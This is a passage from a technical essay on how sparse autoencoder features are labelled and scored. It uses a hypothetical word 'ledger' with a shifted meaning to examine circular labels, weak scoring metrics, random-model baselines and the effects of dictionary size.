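A label is circular to the extent that the explainer would have written it whatever the word meant to the model. Suppose the explainer relies on its own knowledge of English and would write this label 80% of the time whether M is true or false. The last factor is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the label does not change the odds. Now suppose the feature also fires on invoices and bank statements, and the explainer sees only those passages, none of which contains "ledger". It might write "financial records" with probability 0.8 if M is true and 0.1 if M is false, and the label would then multiply the odds by 8.

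A label can be circular in this way only if its examples contain the word, which depends on where the examples come from. Most public labels are based on web text. An invented string that never occurs there can't be in the stored examples, so the labels of the features it activates aren't circular, at least until someone collects new examples from the model's own output. Web text does contain "ledger", nearly always in the sense of an account book. A label based on that text may describe the text accurately, but applying it to this model's reasoning assumes that the word has kept its meaning, which is what the researcher wanted to find out.

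### What the explainer can write

An explainer given forty passages containing "ledger" can take a shortcut by naming the word, describing the surrounding topic, or giving the word's ordinary sense.

"The word 'ledger'" is true, and by the usual definition of the task it is a good label. *SAGE* (2025), which describes a system for labelling features through repeated testing, defines an explanation as an accurate description of the input patterns that activate the feature. People also write such labels. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) reanalysed 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand, and ten of them had the label "she". That label is informative because everyone knows what "she" means. "The word 'ledger'" identifies where the feature fires but doesn't answer the original question, and it is the safest of the three labels because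 nobody could mistake it for an answer.

A topic label can look like an answer even though it doesn't interpret the word. In the "ledger" case, it might be "managing computer files", which describes every passage. Explainers sometimes give topic labels even when they understand all the words. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, discuss a feature of Gemma 2 9B whose Neuronpedia label was about coding syntax and web development. When they had a language model write a text to fit that label, about a button on a web page, the feature did not fire. A text about the programming language Dart produced an activation of 135.54, well above the feature's listed maximum of 80.589 on Neuronpedia. The explainer had described the general area and missed the specific trigger. An explainer that can't make sense of "ledger" has even more reason to give the topic instead, because it understands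 only the surrounding words.

The ordinary sense is the most misleading of the three, because it is specific and sounds like a discovery. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss a similar temptation among human researchers in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. OpenAI found a neuron whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would prefer a new term, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that the network's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out. With "ledger", the familiar name is already in the text, and the explainer only has to assume it has its ordinary meaning.

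Another example from He and colleagues shows how wrong the obvious reading of a word can be. GPT-5 had labelled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence full of such verbs ("checks", "signs", "sends") did not activate it. The improved label was film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text listing several invented titles of that kind produced an activation of 12.44, when the highest on record was 2.969. These results are good evidence against GPT-5's label but weaker evidence for the new one, because the text that activated the feature contained both film titles and the word "Hates". The feature might fire on "Hates" in any context.

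### The passages that would decide it

The same gap appears when we sort the "ledger" passages. Suppose the researcher suspects that the model uses "ledger" to mean the limits a user has set on its work. The passages then fall into four cells, depending on whether they contain the word and whether they are about such limits.

| | About limits set by the user | Not about limits set by the user |
|---|---|---|
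| **Contains "ledger"** | "The ledger rules out deleting files, so I'll ask first." (40 activating passages) | "The clerk entered the payment in the ledger." (no passages) |
| **Does not contain "ledger"** | "The user told me not to delete files, so I'll ask first." (no passages) | "Simmer the onions until they soften." (40 random passages) |

All 40 activating passages are in the top left cell, and all 40 random ones are in the bottom right. A scorer using the label "the word 'ledger'" accepts every activating passage and rejects every random one, so the label's balanced accuracy is ½ × (40/40 + 40/40) = 1. "Managing computer files" also scores 1, because all the activating passages are about files and none of the random ones are. The label the researcher suspects is right, "limits set by the user", scores 1 as well.

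"Financial records" also scores 1, but only if the scorer repeats the explainer's mistake of taking "ledger" in its ordinary sense. A more careful scorer might reject all 40 passages because none involves money, which would cut the score to 0.5.

Collecting more passages of the same two kinds would not help, because every label would still score 1 even with 4,000 of each. The researcher needs passages from the two empty cells, say 20 like the clerk's sentence and 20 like the one about the user's instructions. The results on those passages will depend on what the feature responds to.

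| Label | Original 80 passages | All 120, if the feature fires on the word | All 120, if the feature fires on the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "ledger" | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Financial records | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Managing computer files | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Limits set by the user | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The 0.67 in the third column is the score if the feature fires on the word. There are now 60 activating passages, and a scorer using "managing computer files" accepts 40 of them but rejects the 20 about clerks. Of the 60 non-activating passages, it rejects the 40 recipes but wrongly accepts the 20 about the user's instructions. The score is ½ × (40/60 + 40/60) = 0.67.

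A researcher can break the two remaining ties by redrawing the table around a different suspected meaning and adding the missing passages, which have that meaning but not the word. If the meaning is "financial records", these are passages about bank statements that don't contain "ledger". Suppose the feature fires only on the word "ledger", and the researcher adds 20 such passages. The label "the word 'ledger'" still scores 1, while "financial records" wrongly predicts that the feature fires on all 20 and falls to ½ × (60/60 + 60/80) = 0.875. Similarly, passages in which the model renames files without any restriction would separate "managing computer files" from "limits set by the user".

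Passages that contain the word without the concept, or the concept without the word, are rare in a random sample, so somebody has to look for them or write them. To test features that supposedly track reasoning, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses text that contains cue words like "wait" but no reasoning, and reasoning rewritten in different words.

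### Circularity is not the same as ambiguity

The "ledger" labels have a second fault, which is that several labels fit all the evidence equally well. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It often accompanies circularity, but either can occur without the other.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give an example of underdetermination where the meaning of the word, "children", is not in doubt. They were looking for the features that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, and they found one that seemed to respond specifically to plural nouns for people. If one compares only "The child plays" with "The children play", this looks like a feature for plural nouns in general, because "children" fits both readings. Testing the feature on "dogs" and "tables" shows which reading is right.

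A circular label, on the other hand, can look unambiguous. Only one description might fit all forty "ledger" passages and still be wrong, because the explainer misread the word they all depend on. Adding nouns settled the "children" case because each noun's meaning was known, but adding "ledger" passages only repeats the word whose meaning is in question.

An ambiguous label is also more useful than a circular one. "Plural nouns" was too broad, but it ruled out many other things the feature might have been, so a researcher can start from a label like that and narrow it down. In the "ledger" case, the label "financial records" rules out nothing about the model's meaning if the explainer would have written it anyway. A researcher should set aside a circular label like this and look for other examples.

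McCann describes the opposite problem, in which one label fits many features. "Plural nouns" labelled 101 of the 722 features in the hand-labelled set. The annotators' notes show that these features differed, with one applying to algebra and another to scientific writing. The figure overstates the difficulty for someone working with a single SAE, because the 101 features came from two models and 18 layers, and a model probably represents plurals at more than one layer. Still, a label can be accurate and rest on familiar words without identifying which feature it belongs to. If "ledger" activates a feature labelled "rules", the researcher has to work out which "rules" feature it is.

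### But isn't this how everyone learns words?

A serious objection is that people learn most words from use rather than definitions, and language models learn all of theirs from text. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains the principle with Word2vec, an early neural network that learned to predict a missing word from the words around it. Its only information was which words occur together, yet words with similar meanings ended up close to each other in its internal space. The underlying idea, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis, is that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. If contexts were enough for Word2vec, a capable explainer ought to learn something about "ledger" from forty of them.

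The label is circular if the explainer takes it from the word itself, but not if it relies on the rest of the sentence. With the word hidden in "The ___ rules out deleting files, so I'll ask first", most readers would guess "policy" or "agreement", whereas "Check the ___. Fine. Continue" gives them nothing to go on. A simple check is to blank out the word in every passage and ask the explainer for a new label. If "financial records" disappears when "ledger" does, it came from the word. If the new label is "rules or permissions", the contexts contained evidence that the explainer's knowledge of English had obscured.

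The objection is therefore strongest for invented strings that appear in varied and informative sentences, because the explainer knows no ordinary sense for them and must use the context. It is weaker for a familiar word in a shifted sense, where the evidence from forty passages has to outweigh everything the explainer learned about the word in training. It fails for passages like o3's "illusions illusions marinade", where the surrounding words are as obscure as the one in question.

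Even where the objection succeeds, and an explainer correctly works out that "ledger" means the user's limits in these passages, the feature may still be a single-token feature that would fire on "ledger" in a novel about Victorian clerks. How the model uses the word is well worth knowing, but the researcher could have learned it by reading the passages, and they don't show whether this feature has anything to do with that use.

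The distributional hypothesis is also about comparisons between words. Word2vec placed a word by its resemblance to others, and Grindrod argues that such a system represents a word's meaning through its pattern of nearness to other words, rather than its position alone. Grindrod isn't writing about feature labels, but the same point applies. If every example of a feature contains "ledger", we have no other word to compare it with. We would need examples where the feature fires on other expressions, such as "policy", "permission" or "you asked me not to". The theory behind the objection therefore supports looking for independent examples.

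### A label that does not depend on the name

Some features already have such examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In a dictionary of about a million features, they found one that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. One of their test functions was named "bar", a common programming placeholder that doesn't indicate what the code does.

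The feature fired on later uses of "bar" when the code defined "bar" to return x + y, but not when it returned x * y. The feature also fired at the end of any function definition that performed addition, whatever the function's name. In the terms of the "ledger" table, the examples include the name without the meaning and the meaning without the name, and the feature fired only when the meaning was present.

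A harder test made the definition indirect. In one program, "foo" added two numbers and "bar" only called "foo". The feature fired on "bar". In the other program, "bar" called "goo", which multiplied, and the feature did not fire. Both programs contained a plus sign, so a feature that merely reacted to an earlier plus sign would have fired in both. To distinguish the two programs, the model had to follow the definition from one function to the next.

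The label is not circular here, because someone could throw out every example that contains "bar" and still write the label "functions that add numbers" from the rest. The label then adds new information about "bar" in a particular program, which is that the model is treating it as an adding function. Anyone can also read the code to see whether a function adds. Templeton and colleagues chose programming partly because it allows precise statements about what is correct. When they forced the feature to five times its maximum activation on a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that the function returned the sum.

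Templeton and colleagues first noticed another feature when it fired on "rihgt", a misspelt variable name in a short program. The feature did not fire when "rihgt" appeared in a request for street directions, but it did fire on code that divided by zero and contained no misspelling. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code. Given only the first example, "typing errors" or "the string 'rihgt'" would have been a natural label.

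The two cases establish that a feature can respond to a meaning even when an arbitrary name expresses it, and that a label can be informative about a name that played no part in producing the label. They do not establish that most features behave this way. Templeton and colleagues chose these two because they were interesting, tested them by hand, and do not report how many others would pass. They also say they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that fits its description.

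Many features will probably fall between "bar" and "ledger", with the word in some of their examples. The remedy for all of them is to remove the passages that contain the word and write the label again from the rest. If 30 of 40 passages remain and the label hardly changes, the circularity had little effect on it. If only three remain, the new label depends on those three, however many the explainer originally saw.

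### The other loop, between explainer and scorer

Automated labelling is also circular in another sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that language models both write and judge the labels, with little human oversight, which they call a self-referential loop. The loop is hard to break because no feature comes with a correct label to check the result against.

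They responded by building software that brings human judgement back into labelling. Three language models each labelled all 16,384 features in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, and the software treated agreement among the models as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists do with independent coders. Three experts then spent about two hours each sorting a sample of the features by whether the labels were adequate and, if not, what had gone wrong. The software extended their judgements to the remaining features.

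The experts caught between 67% and 87% of the features that fired on no coherent pattern, whereas a rule based on scores alone caught 10% and passed 58% as well explained. Across all the categories together, though, each expert did only slightly better than the rule, and the clear improvement came from combining the three. One of the paper's authors decided the answers that Kim and colleagues treated as correct, consulting the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 before settling each one, so those answers were not entirely independent either.

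Kim and colleagues are concerned with who judges the label. The circularity they describe affects every automatically labelled feature, even one whose examples are all in plain English, and a competent outside judge could remove it. The circularity in the "ledger" case comes from the evidence. A human expert given the same forty passages would see the same uninterpreted word and might well write "financial records" too. A feature with plenty of independent examples avoids this problem even if a single language model both writes and scores its label.

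The two loops make each other worse. Three explainers that learned English from similar text will probably all take "ledger" to mean an account book, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Kim and colleagues recognise that agreement may only reflect shared biases, so they add three kinds of score as a safeguard. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the explainers, is also the scorer for two of them. The third needs no scorer and uses numerical representations of meaning to measure how close the label is to each passage. "Financial records" would presumably be closer to a passage containing "ledger" than to a recipe, so all three scores could favour the same wrong label.

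People can be influenced in a similar way. One of the three experts tended to read the explainers' shared description before looking at the examples, and later had to reverse three judgements. In one case the description was "missing". The expert found few matches for that idea in the examples and rejected the label, then looked more closely and noticed that phrases like "citation omitted" expressed it. The two experts who formed their own view first did not have this problem. This is very little evidence, but someone who looks up an unfamiliar word would be wise to read the passages before the label.

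Another expert wanted a text box, which the software didn't have, for typing new text to see whether the feature fires. Our researcher would need only two sentences to start, one about a clerk who enters a payment in a ledger and one about a user who doesn't want any files deleted.

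## Does a high score show that a label is right?

A score measures how well a label predicts where a feature fires. A score of 0.97 for the label "financial records" does not by itself confirm what a word means to the model, though it may seem to. One way to find out how far such scores depend on meaning is to compute them for an untrained model.

### Good scores from an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model. One was the trained model, and another had the random weights that Pythia starts with before training. In two more, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, including the embeddings in one version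 but not in the other. The fifth, a control, kept its trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the labels, and used fuzzing as the main score. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The smallest randomised models scored noticeably worse than their trained counterparts, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for a single-layer model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which matters because the models people most want to interpret are large.

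A random network can produce well-labelled features because it treats each token consistently. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse list of the properties present and D contains their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same sparse list, so an SAE can still recover it. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, and in toy experiments random networks sometimes made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more. In the control, a token has no consistent direction for the SAE to find.

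Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let p_v be the share of a feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token v. The entropy of these shares, −Σ p_v log p_v, is zero if the feature fires on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy increased from the early layers to the late ones. In the randomised models it stayed low, because features fired on only one or a few tokens. The paper prints a small random sample of features from the largest model. The highest entropy among the 32 features from the two versions with no trained weights is 0.17, while the lowest among the trained model's features from layer 16 onwards is 0.41.

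One of the 32 has the label "The token 'old' indicating age", which scored 0.971. The feature fires on "44-year-old", but it also fires on the same three letters in "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". The model was untrained, so it could not have learned what "old" means. The explainer added "indicating age" based on ordinary English usage. This addition was unlikely to lower the score, since "old" usually does indicate age in ordinary text. Naming the token was enough to get the high score, so the score doesn't support the claim about age.

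A label for an unfamiliar word could easily score well even if it gets the meaning wrong. If a feature fires on every "vantage", the label "the token 'vantage', indicating a favourable position" should score well whether the model uses the word to mean a favourable position, a record of the conversation or nothing. This is an inference from ordinary tokens, since nobody seems to have measured label accuracy on novel terms directly.

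Another of the 32 labels, "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946. In all five passages printed for that label's feature, the feature fires on the token "cou", in words like "couple" and the French "Parcourez". The label may have fitted other passages better ("merci beaucoup" also contains "cou"), but a reader who saw only the label and the score would have had no reason to doubt the label.

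Heap and colleagues leave open that SAEs find something of interest in trained models. Some of the trained model's features had both high entropy and high scores, whereas in the randomised models labels generally scored worse the more tokens a feature fired on. A high score is better evidence when the feature fires on many different tokens, because the label must then describe something they share, so it is worth checking the spread of tokens before the score. But the spread is only a rough guide to abstraction, because a feature that fires on any word ending in "-ing" would also have high entropy.

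### Nearly random features in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and restricted the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, each feature's decoder direction started at random, and training could turn it by no more than about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point). They tested labels for 200 features from an SAE of this kind on Gemma 2 2B. The labels' average accuracy in predicting which passages activated a feature was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an SAE trained without the restriction.

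This result does only limited damage to labels, because a label describes when a feature fires. The encoder determines that, and in this baseline it was trained freely. When Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The score evidently depends heavily on learning when a feature should fire and hardly at all on learning the right direction. The result does undermine the inference from "this label predicts the feature" to "this feature is a unit that the model uses". Even in a test of cause and effect, where they edited features to change facts such as which country Paris is in, the baselines scored 0.73 and normal SAEs scored 0.72.

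Their other experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs found. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most frequent.

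The last detail matters for unfamiliar words because their meanings may well be rare. If the SAE has no feature for such a meaning, the word will activate features for other things, and each of those may have an accurate, high-scoring label. The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in language, so the percentages may not apply to real models. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves.

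### Does the score depend on the label at all?

A rule that counts marks and ignores the label can also score well. In Chen's comparison, which used 500 features of GPT-2 small, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 on stored fuzzing tests, while language models that used the labels reached 0.838. The rule had an advantage because it was given the number of marks in each non-activating passage. A version without that information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

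Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and when Chen retested one of them without the clue, its scores stayed at the same level. On natural stretches of text without such clues, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when given the right label and 0.013 when given another feature's label. So labels carry information, though 0.331 is a modest correlation.

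Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label, and only if a shuffled label (one taken from another feature) fails to do the same. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not catch the "old" label's mistaken claim about age. A shuffled label wouldn't mention "old" and would score badly, so the original would pass.

### Better labels with worse scores

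Labels can also score too low, as Parkhamchuk and Payne found in *Automating interpretability with agents* (2026). They began by reading the Delphi labels for the first 50 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B and judging them by five criteria, including whether a label covers most of its feature's activations and is short enough to use. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed.

| Type of failure | Labels | Example |
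|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input when the feature is mainly about the next token | 7 | A feature that anticipates a word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words listing days and times, for a feature about the timing of formal events |

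Of the 19 labels that failed, only two were plainly false, three were hard to use, and 14 could mislead a reader without being simply wrong. The sample is small and comes from one SAE. Even if we treat the first 50 features as a random draw, the 38% failure rate is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 52%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three ways of labelling 27 features. Delphi generated labels from examples in the usual way. An agent, a language model with tools, could also test its ideas on new text and change a feature's activation to see the effect. Human experts, who were interpretability researchers, could do the same through Neuronpedia. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated labels and scored all the labels.

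| Source of label | Detection | Fuzzing | Similarity of label to examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts came last on every measure and won on only one of the 27 features. (The summary at the top of the post puts their detection score next to the other two's averages. On a like-for-like basis, they trailed Delphi by 27 points on detection and 16 on average.)

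One example casts doubt on whether the experts' labels were really that much worse. Delphi's label for one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and their label scored 59%. Yet every passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the experts', so a scorer that applied both correctly would accept at least as many activating passages with the experts' label. That label should lose points only on non-activating passages that contain "thus far" or "to date", which can't be common. Most of the gap must come from the scorer having trouble applying a more complicated description.

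In a second example, closer to the problem of unfamiliar words, the experts described a feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. Their manual tests supported the description, but it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, well below the 50% expected from guessing. An accurate label for a word with a shifted meaning would also describe an unusual use, such as "'ledger' used for the limits a user has set". The scorer would have to recognise that use in each passage, whereas with the label "the word 'ledger'" it would only have to find the word. This is a single feature, but it suggests that the uninformative label could score higher than the correct one.

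Parkhamchuk and Payne read their results as weak evidence that scores have a ceiling, because many features are too messy for any short label to predict well, and that better explainers won't help much. When they grouped the features by the share of activation that fell on the most common token, the best available labels averaged 91.6% for the most concentrated group and 76.7% for the most diffuse. Each group contained only five features, but the pattern agrees with what Heap and colleagues found in randomised models.

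However, the experts' results are poor evidence for a ceiling on scores. If the features were limiting the scores, careful labels should score about as well as Delphi's, but they scored far worse. The scorer seems to be a large part of the problem. The quality of the experts' labels is also somewhat uncertain, because the main evidence for it is that the labels met criteria Parkhamchuk and Payne had chosen themselves.

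Treating the score as the goal shaped how the agent worked. On one feature, it tested four theories over five rounds, then made 45 attempts at rewording its label for a gain of 2%. It rarely used its tool for changing activations, because what it learned there did not raise the score. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the highest-scoring result. A researcher who generates twenty labels for a feature that fires on "ledger" and keeps the highest-scoring one would also be selecting for score.

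### Bad labels and bad features

A low score doesn't show whether the fault lies with the label or the feature. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, separate the two with four measures. For the first, clarity, a language model writes new texts from the label, and the test compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text:

clarity = |2 × P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

Here a_c is the activation on a text written from the label and a_n the activation on an ordinary one. Clarity is 0.8 if the written text has the higher activation in 90% of these comparisons, and 0 if it does in half of them. Responsiveness uses the same formula on existing texts, after a language model has judged which of them contain the concept. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations all fall on texts with the concept. Faithfulness measures whether raising the feature's activation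 makes the model write about the concept.

These scores are more useful in combination than alone. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", as in "experience under her belt", whose label was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the real passages that activated the feature contained the word "belt". Clarity was low because texts written from the label did not activate the feature. The problem was the label rather than the feature. For another feature, the label captured the main concept but purity was low. That feature responded to several unrelated things, and rewording the label could not change that.

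A label can have these faults and still get a high simulation score. Puri and colleagues examined a random sample of 1,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using descriptions from an explainer that other researchers had trained to do well on simulation. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than the whole sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

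Clarity is the most useful of the text-based measures for the "ledger" problem, because its test passages come from the label and not from the feature's own examples. For "financial records", a language model would supply the passages about bank statements that the researcher would otherwise have to find or write. Those passages may well mention ledgers, so the researcher should tell the model not to use the word. The label "the word 'ledger'" would still pass, because its test passages have to contain the word. Clarity can therefore expose a wrong meaning, but a label that only names a token can score well without interpreting the feature.

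### Judging a feature without a label

One way to avoid the problems with labels is to leave them out. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) counts a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't, without having to put the difference into words. This is attractive for a concept that English has no word for, since an explainer would probably replace it with the nearest familiar one.

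In Paulo and Belrose's main test, a player sees five passages of 32 tokens, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the fifth, the intruder. The test marks the tokens on which the feature fires, and marks random tokens in the intruder so that the marks don't give it away. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose played it themselves on 105 features from a small model and averaged 64%, or 78% on passages from the top tenth of activation strengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. A cheaper version of the test has no player and measures whether activating passages resemble one another more than they resemble other text.

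The intruder game is too easy for a feature that fires on one odd token. Four passages would have a mark around "vantage" and the fifth would have one around "the". Anybody could find the intruder without knowing what "vantage" meant, and the feature would count as perfectly interpretable. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with SAEs on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. It reports that features for particular amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, were interpretable "by construction", and that they partly drove an apparent link between how interpretable features were and how stable they were.

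The researcher could make the game informative by choosing a harder intruder, a passage that contains "vantage" but doesn't activate the feature, and marking the word there too. A player who still finds the intruder must be using the context, so the feature responds to more than the token. If a large and varied collection contains no such passage, the feature is probably a single-token feature and should be labeled as one.

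Blanking out the word works in the intruder test as it does for labels, provided the intruder has a blank too. A player who still picks out the intruder must have found something that the other contexts share.

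## How does dictionary size change what a word seems to mean?

Whoever trains an SAE decides how many features it has, and that decision affects what a researcher finds when looking up a word. The same word may have no feature of its own in a small dictionary, one in a larger dictionary and several in an even larger one, and the labels may differ between dictionaries.

### Does the word get a feature at all?

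Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and checked which concepts had a feature in each. They gave the model a short prompt that ended in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet labelled those features, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept. Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest SAE. An SAE can therefore lack a feature for a word even when the model can give detailed facts about it.

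The 60% also depends on labels. A label like "the name Hackney" would presumably have passed, so some of the features counted in that figure may respond to a borough's name rather than to the place.

Whether a concept has a feature depends largely on how common it is. The researchers tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared the results with how often each word occurred in text like the SAE's training data. They also had to allow for dead features, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have a feature at a frequency slightly below this:

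threshold ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

The threshold is about 1,000 occurrences per billion tokens with one million live features, and about 83 with 12 million. A word that occurs once per billion tokens is about 83 times too rare for the largest of these SAEs. Meeting the threshold would take a dictionary with roughly a billion live features, or nearly three billion in total if 65% of the features died again.

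Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of why common concepts come first. Suppose concept i is present on a share p_i of tokens, and L_i(n_i) is the SAE's loss on that concept once it has n_i features for it. Training then has to divide N features among the concepts so as to minimise:

Σ p_i L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = N

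If one feature is enough to represent any concept, the best dictionary of N features has one for each of the N most common concepts and none for the rest.

This is a problem for words that a model uses mainly in its reasoning. Suppose a word occurs 10 times per billion tokens of web text, and a reasoning model uses it 8,000 times as often in its chain of thought, or 80,000 times per billion tokens. That ratio is close to the one for o3's "marinade". An SAE with 12 million live features would probably have no feature for the word if it was trained on web text, but would almost certainly have one if it was trained on the model's reasoning. A mixture with only 0.1% reasoning would contain the word 0.001 × 80,000 + 0.999 × 10 ≈ 90 times per billion tokens, which is just above the threshold, so adding even that little of the model's reasoning to web text could be enough for the SAE to learn a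 feature for the word.

This calculation assumes that the relevant frequency is the word's frequency in the SAE's training text. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether it was, because that text closely resembled the text Sonnet had learned from. They also chose words with few other common meanings. For a familiar word in a shifted sense, one would have to count only the occurrences of that sense, which may be far rarer than the word. An SAE could have an excellent feature for "ledger" as an account book and none for "ledger" as the limits a user has set.

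### When the word has no feature of its own

The SAE still has to represent the activation at that word somehow. Any activation is the sum of what the SAE rebuilds and what it misses:

x = x̂ + e

Part of the word's meaning may be in x̂, spread over features for other things. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, though neither label names it. If the first feature fired more strongly and a researcher read only its label, they would learn only that the word refers to a large non-capital city. We can tell whether such a description is complete only if we already know the word.

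The rest of the meaning is in e, the part of the activation that the SAE misses. The squared length of e is the reconstruction error. No label describes e, because labels describe only features. The three SAEs for Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they missed up to 35%.

The error tends to be larger where a concept is missing from the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. The larger one had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller one had nothing similar. On text where that feature fired, the smaller SAE's average error was 22% higher than elsewhere (3.29 compared with 2.70), while the larger SAE's was only 13% higher (2.52 compared with 2.23). The pattern was similar across all 657 features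 of the larger SAE that had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

A researcher can make the same comparison for an unfamiliar word by measuring the SAE's error at the word and on ordinary tokens nearby. If the error is unusually high at the word, the labels describe less of the activation than usual. A normal error is only mildly reassuring, because the SAE normally misses a good deal, which could include what is distinctive about the word.

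### One feature for San Francisco, then eleven

Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE for Sonnet, two in the next size up, and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Bricken and colleagues had named this pattern feature splitting. In their small model, the 512-feature dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 that encoded ordinary text.

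Splitting can explain features that at first look trivial. Bricken and colleagues found that their smallest dictionaries contained many single-token features, such as one that fired on every " P" at the start of a word. It was not obvious why the model would use capacity on these. Larger dictionaries contained many features for the same token, each of which fired in a different context and affected the model's output differently. One had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the". The general feature for "the" in mathematical writing promoted words like "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower version for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup".

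A small dictionary may have one feature that fires on every "ledger" even if the model distinguishes between the word's senses. A larger dictionary may have separate features for account books and for the user's limits, provided both senses are common enough. This helps when a familiar word has shifted its meaning, but narrower features probably have fewer independent examples. A feature that isolates the new sense by firing on "ledger" in passages about permissions may fire on no other word, so its label would be circular.

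Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries return rough summaries of it. If so, readings from different sizes should be compatible, with the smaller dictionary giving the general idea and the larger one the details. But they also found that several features at one size could merge into a single feature at the next, so features don't simply split as the dictionary grows. Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that smaller ones lack. For instance, Sonnet's two larger SAEs had a group of earthquake features near the one for San Francisco, and the smallest had no corresponding features.

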